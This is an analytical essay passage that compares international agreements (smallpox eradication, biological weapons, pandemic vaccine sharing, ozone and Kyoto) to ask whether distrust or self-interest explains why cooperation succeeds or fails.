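In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. It donated much of the vaccine, and the United States supplied money and specialists. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Smallpox eradication follows the weakest-effort rule, because a single country where the virus still circulated would have forced all the others to keep vaccinating. Yet it required little trust, because a country where smallpox was spreading saved lives by stopping it at home, whatever its neighbours did. Countries already free of the disease also had a strong reason to pay for eradication elsewhere. Protection against smallpox cost the United States about $150 million in 1968, while the main eradication campaign, from 1967 to 1979, cost the whole world about $300 million. The United States could have paid for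 the entire campaign and recovered the money from the savings in two years.

Rivals could not exploit a country for vaccinating its people against smallpox. Governments sometimes concealed outbreaks, but smallpox causes a conspicuous rash and infects no animals in nature, so health workers could search for remaining cases and eventually confirm that none were left.

The final years of the smallpox eradication campaign overlapped with the Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same reasons to distrust each other in both cases, yet their cooperation succeeded on smallpox and failed on biological weapons. This makes the comparison more informative than most, and it suggests that the difference lay in the payoffs and in what each side could check. The ban required trust in a way the campaign did not. According to Alibek, the Soviet Union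 also produced smallpox virus as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating, and this increased the temptation to violate the ban.

### Virus samples and vaccines

Self-interest discouraged governments from sharing vaccines during COVID-19. Keeping a scarce dose could protect one of their own citizens, while most of the benefit of giving it away went to people abroad. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Meanwhile, rich countries had ordered enough doses directly from manufacturers to vaccinate their populations more than once.

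Some of those vaccine orders were insurance, since nobody knew at first which vaccines would work. Governments may also have doubted that others would share with them. But self-interest is enough to explain why they served their own people first, and they would have had that motive even if they had been sure others would share.

Countries that report new viruses have had reason for distrust. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa quickly alerted the world to the Omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by restricting travel from the region. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Governments responded in 2011 with an influenza framework under which manufacturers sign contracts to set aside part of their production for WHO. Indonesia's refusal therefore helped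 to secure contracts, which reassurance alone would not have provided.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would apply a similar arrangement to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them, including at least 10% as a donation. Signing the contracts beforehand matters because keeping the doses becomes tempting once a pandemic begins.

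Governments have yet to agree on how this would work and missed their original deadline of May 2026. The agreement can't open for signature until they adopt the missing annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes calm talks in September that ended without consensus on issues including the role of laboratories and genetic databases. The databases matter for enforcement because a company that can download a virus's genetic sequence without identifying itself may be able to design a vaccine without signing a contract.

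One of the accord's original architects warned about the delays (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Even if governments finish the annex by May 2027, the United States, a major vaccine producer, may stay out because it left WHO in January 2026.

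### When fear of a rival exceeds fear of catastrophe

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary measures for humanity's survival. He examined attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and attempts to control artificial intelligence since 2014. The summary of his dissertation in the online tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* gives relations between the great powers as the central explanation. No world government can act for humanity, so success depends on whether those powers reach a consensus.

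In each case, leaders could describe the danger as a threat to humanity or as a threat from another country. Sears argues that cooperation fails when the second description prevails and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, the influence and interests of domestic groups, and what leaders believe about the danger.

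Sears's theory doesn't separate distrust from self-interest, because a leader may fear a rival who really would exploit restraint, and Sears also includes the interests of domestic groups among the causes. The 1946 negotiations over atomic energy do fit an explanation based on distrust well. The United States, which alone had the bomb, offered to give it up once an international system of control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. Whichever side gave way would have been vulnerable if the other broke its word. Sears's choice of years also matters, because his study of the biological convention stops in 1972, before the Soviet Union violated it.

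*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, gives more weight to self-interest and to disagreement about the danger. Its author explains in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control of nuclear weapons, and that Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the threat, governments had come to depend on the weapons.

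The article also treats nuclear deterrence as a gamble that may benefit the people who take it. Deterrence is widely thought to make major wars rarer but far more destructive if it fails. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of failing each year. A leader who serves four years faces about a 2% risk, but over two centuries the chance of failure is 63%. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to later ones, which can't offer anything in return. Two governments that trusted each other to stay peaceful would need deterrence less, but leaders who care mainly about their own time in office have little reason to do the slow work of building that trust.

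### Are the successful agreements the easy ones?

The cases differ in many ways besides trust.

| | Countries that had to take part | Cost of doing so | Evidence of the harm | Can others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | At first a few large producers, later all | Low | Strong by 1988 | Mostly |
| Climate | All large emitters | High | Strong on warming, less certain on damage | Mostly |
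| Biological weapons | Any country able to make them | Low for nuclear powers | Clear | Rarely |
| New START | Two | Moderate | Clear | Yes, with inspections |
| Smallpox | Every country with the disease | Very low | Clear | Yes |
| Vaccine sharing | Countries with outbreaks or vaccine factories | High in a pandemic | Clear, but the timing is unknown | Doses yes, use of genetic data often not |

In the smallpox and ozone cases, taking part was cheap, the evidence was strong, and others could see who complied. With only six cases, we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most. Sunstein warns that his own comparison has only two data points, and Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objects that it plays down important differences between ozone depletion and climate change and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

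Choosing different cases could also change the conclusion. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, note that researchers have generally neglected failed attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity. Distrust may have done the most damage in negotiations that never produced a treaty.

Compliance can also mislead, even when it is perfect, because governments help write their targets and may agree only to what they would have done anyway. The Kyoto Protocol allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had already fallen to 70% of that level. Germany accepted an 8% cut after its emissions had fallen by 10%. Both could accept these terms without trusting any other country.

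High emissions also do not prove selfishness. Sunstein points out that other countries may have been unwilling to cut their emissions because the United States refused to. Some of them might have been conditional cooperators, willing to cut if others did, whose distrust turned out to be correct.

If trust were the main constraint, one might expect countries with more trusting populations to comply better. Compliance with the Kyoto Protocol is a rough test of this. In international surveys, people in the Nordic countries are among the most likely to say that most people can be trusted, while people in Bulgaria, Latvia and Romania are much less likely to.

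| | Kyoto target, compared with 1990 | Change in emissions, 1990–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −21% | +6.8% |
| Finland | 0% | +21.5% |
| Norway | +1% | +9.3% |
| Sweden | +4% | −2.3% |
| Bulgaria | −8% | −50% |
| Latvia | −8% | −58.5% |
| Romania | −8% | −46.1% |

In the figures Sunstein reports, the less trusting countries were far ahead of their targets and three of the four Nordic countries were behind. The reason was the collapse of communist-era industry, which had nothing to do with the treaty. Any study that compares trust with compliance across countries has to control for such influences. It also has to measure trust in other governments, because a Dane who trusts strangers may still doubt that other countries will cut their emissions.

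Comparing one country's positions on different problems avoids part of this difficulty. The United States pressed for strict limits on CFCs and then rejected Kyoto, while Britain resisted the CFC limits and then supported Kyoto. A fixed national tendency to trust or distrust other countries can't explain either reversal, but the costs can explain much of both. American companies were well placed to sell substitutes for CFCs while Britain had exports to protect, and by 1997 Britain was already more than halfway to its Kyoto target.
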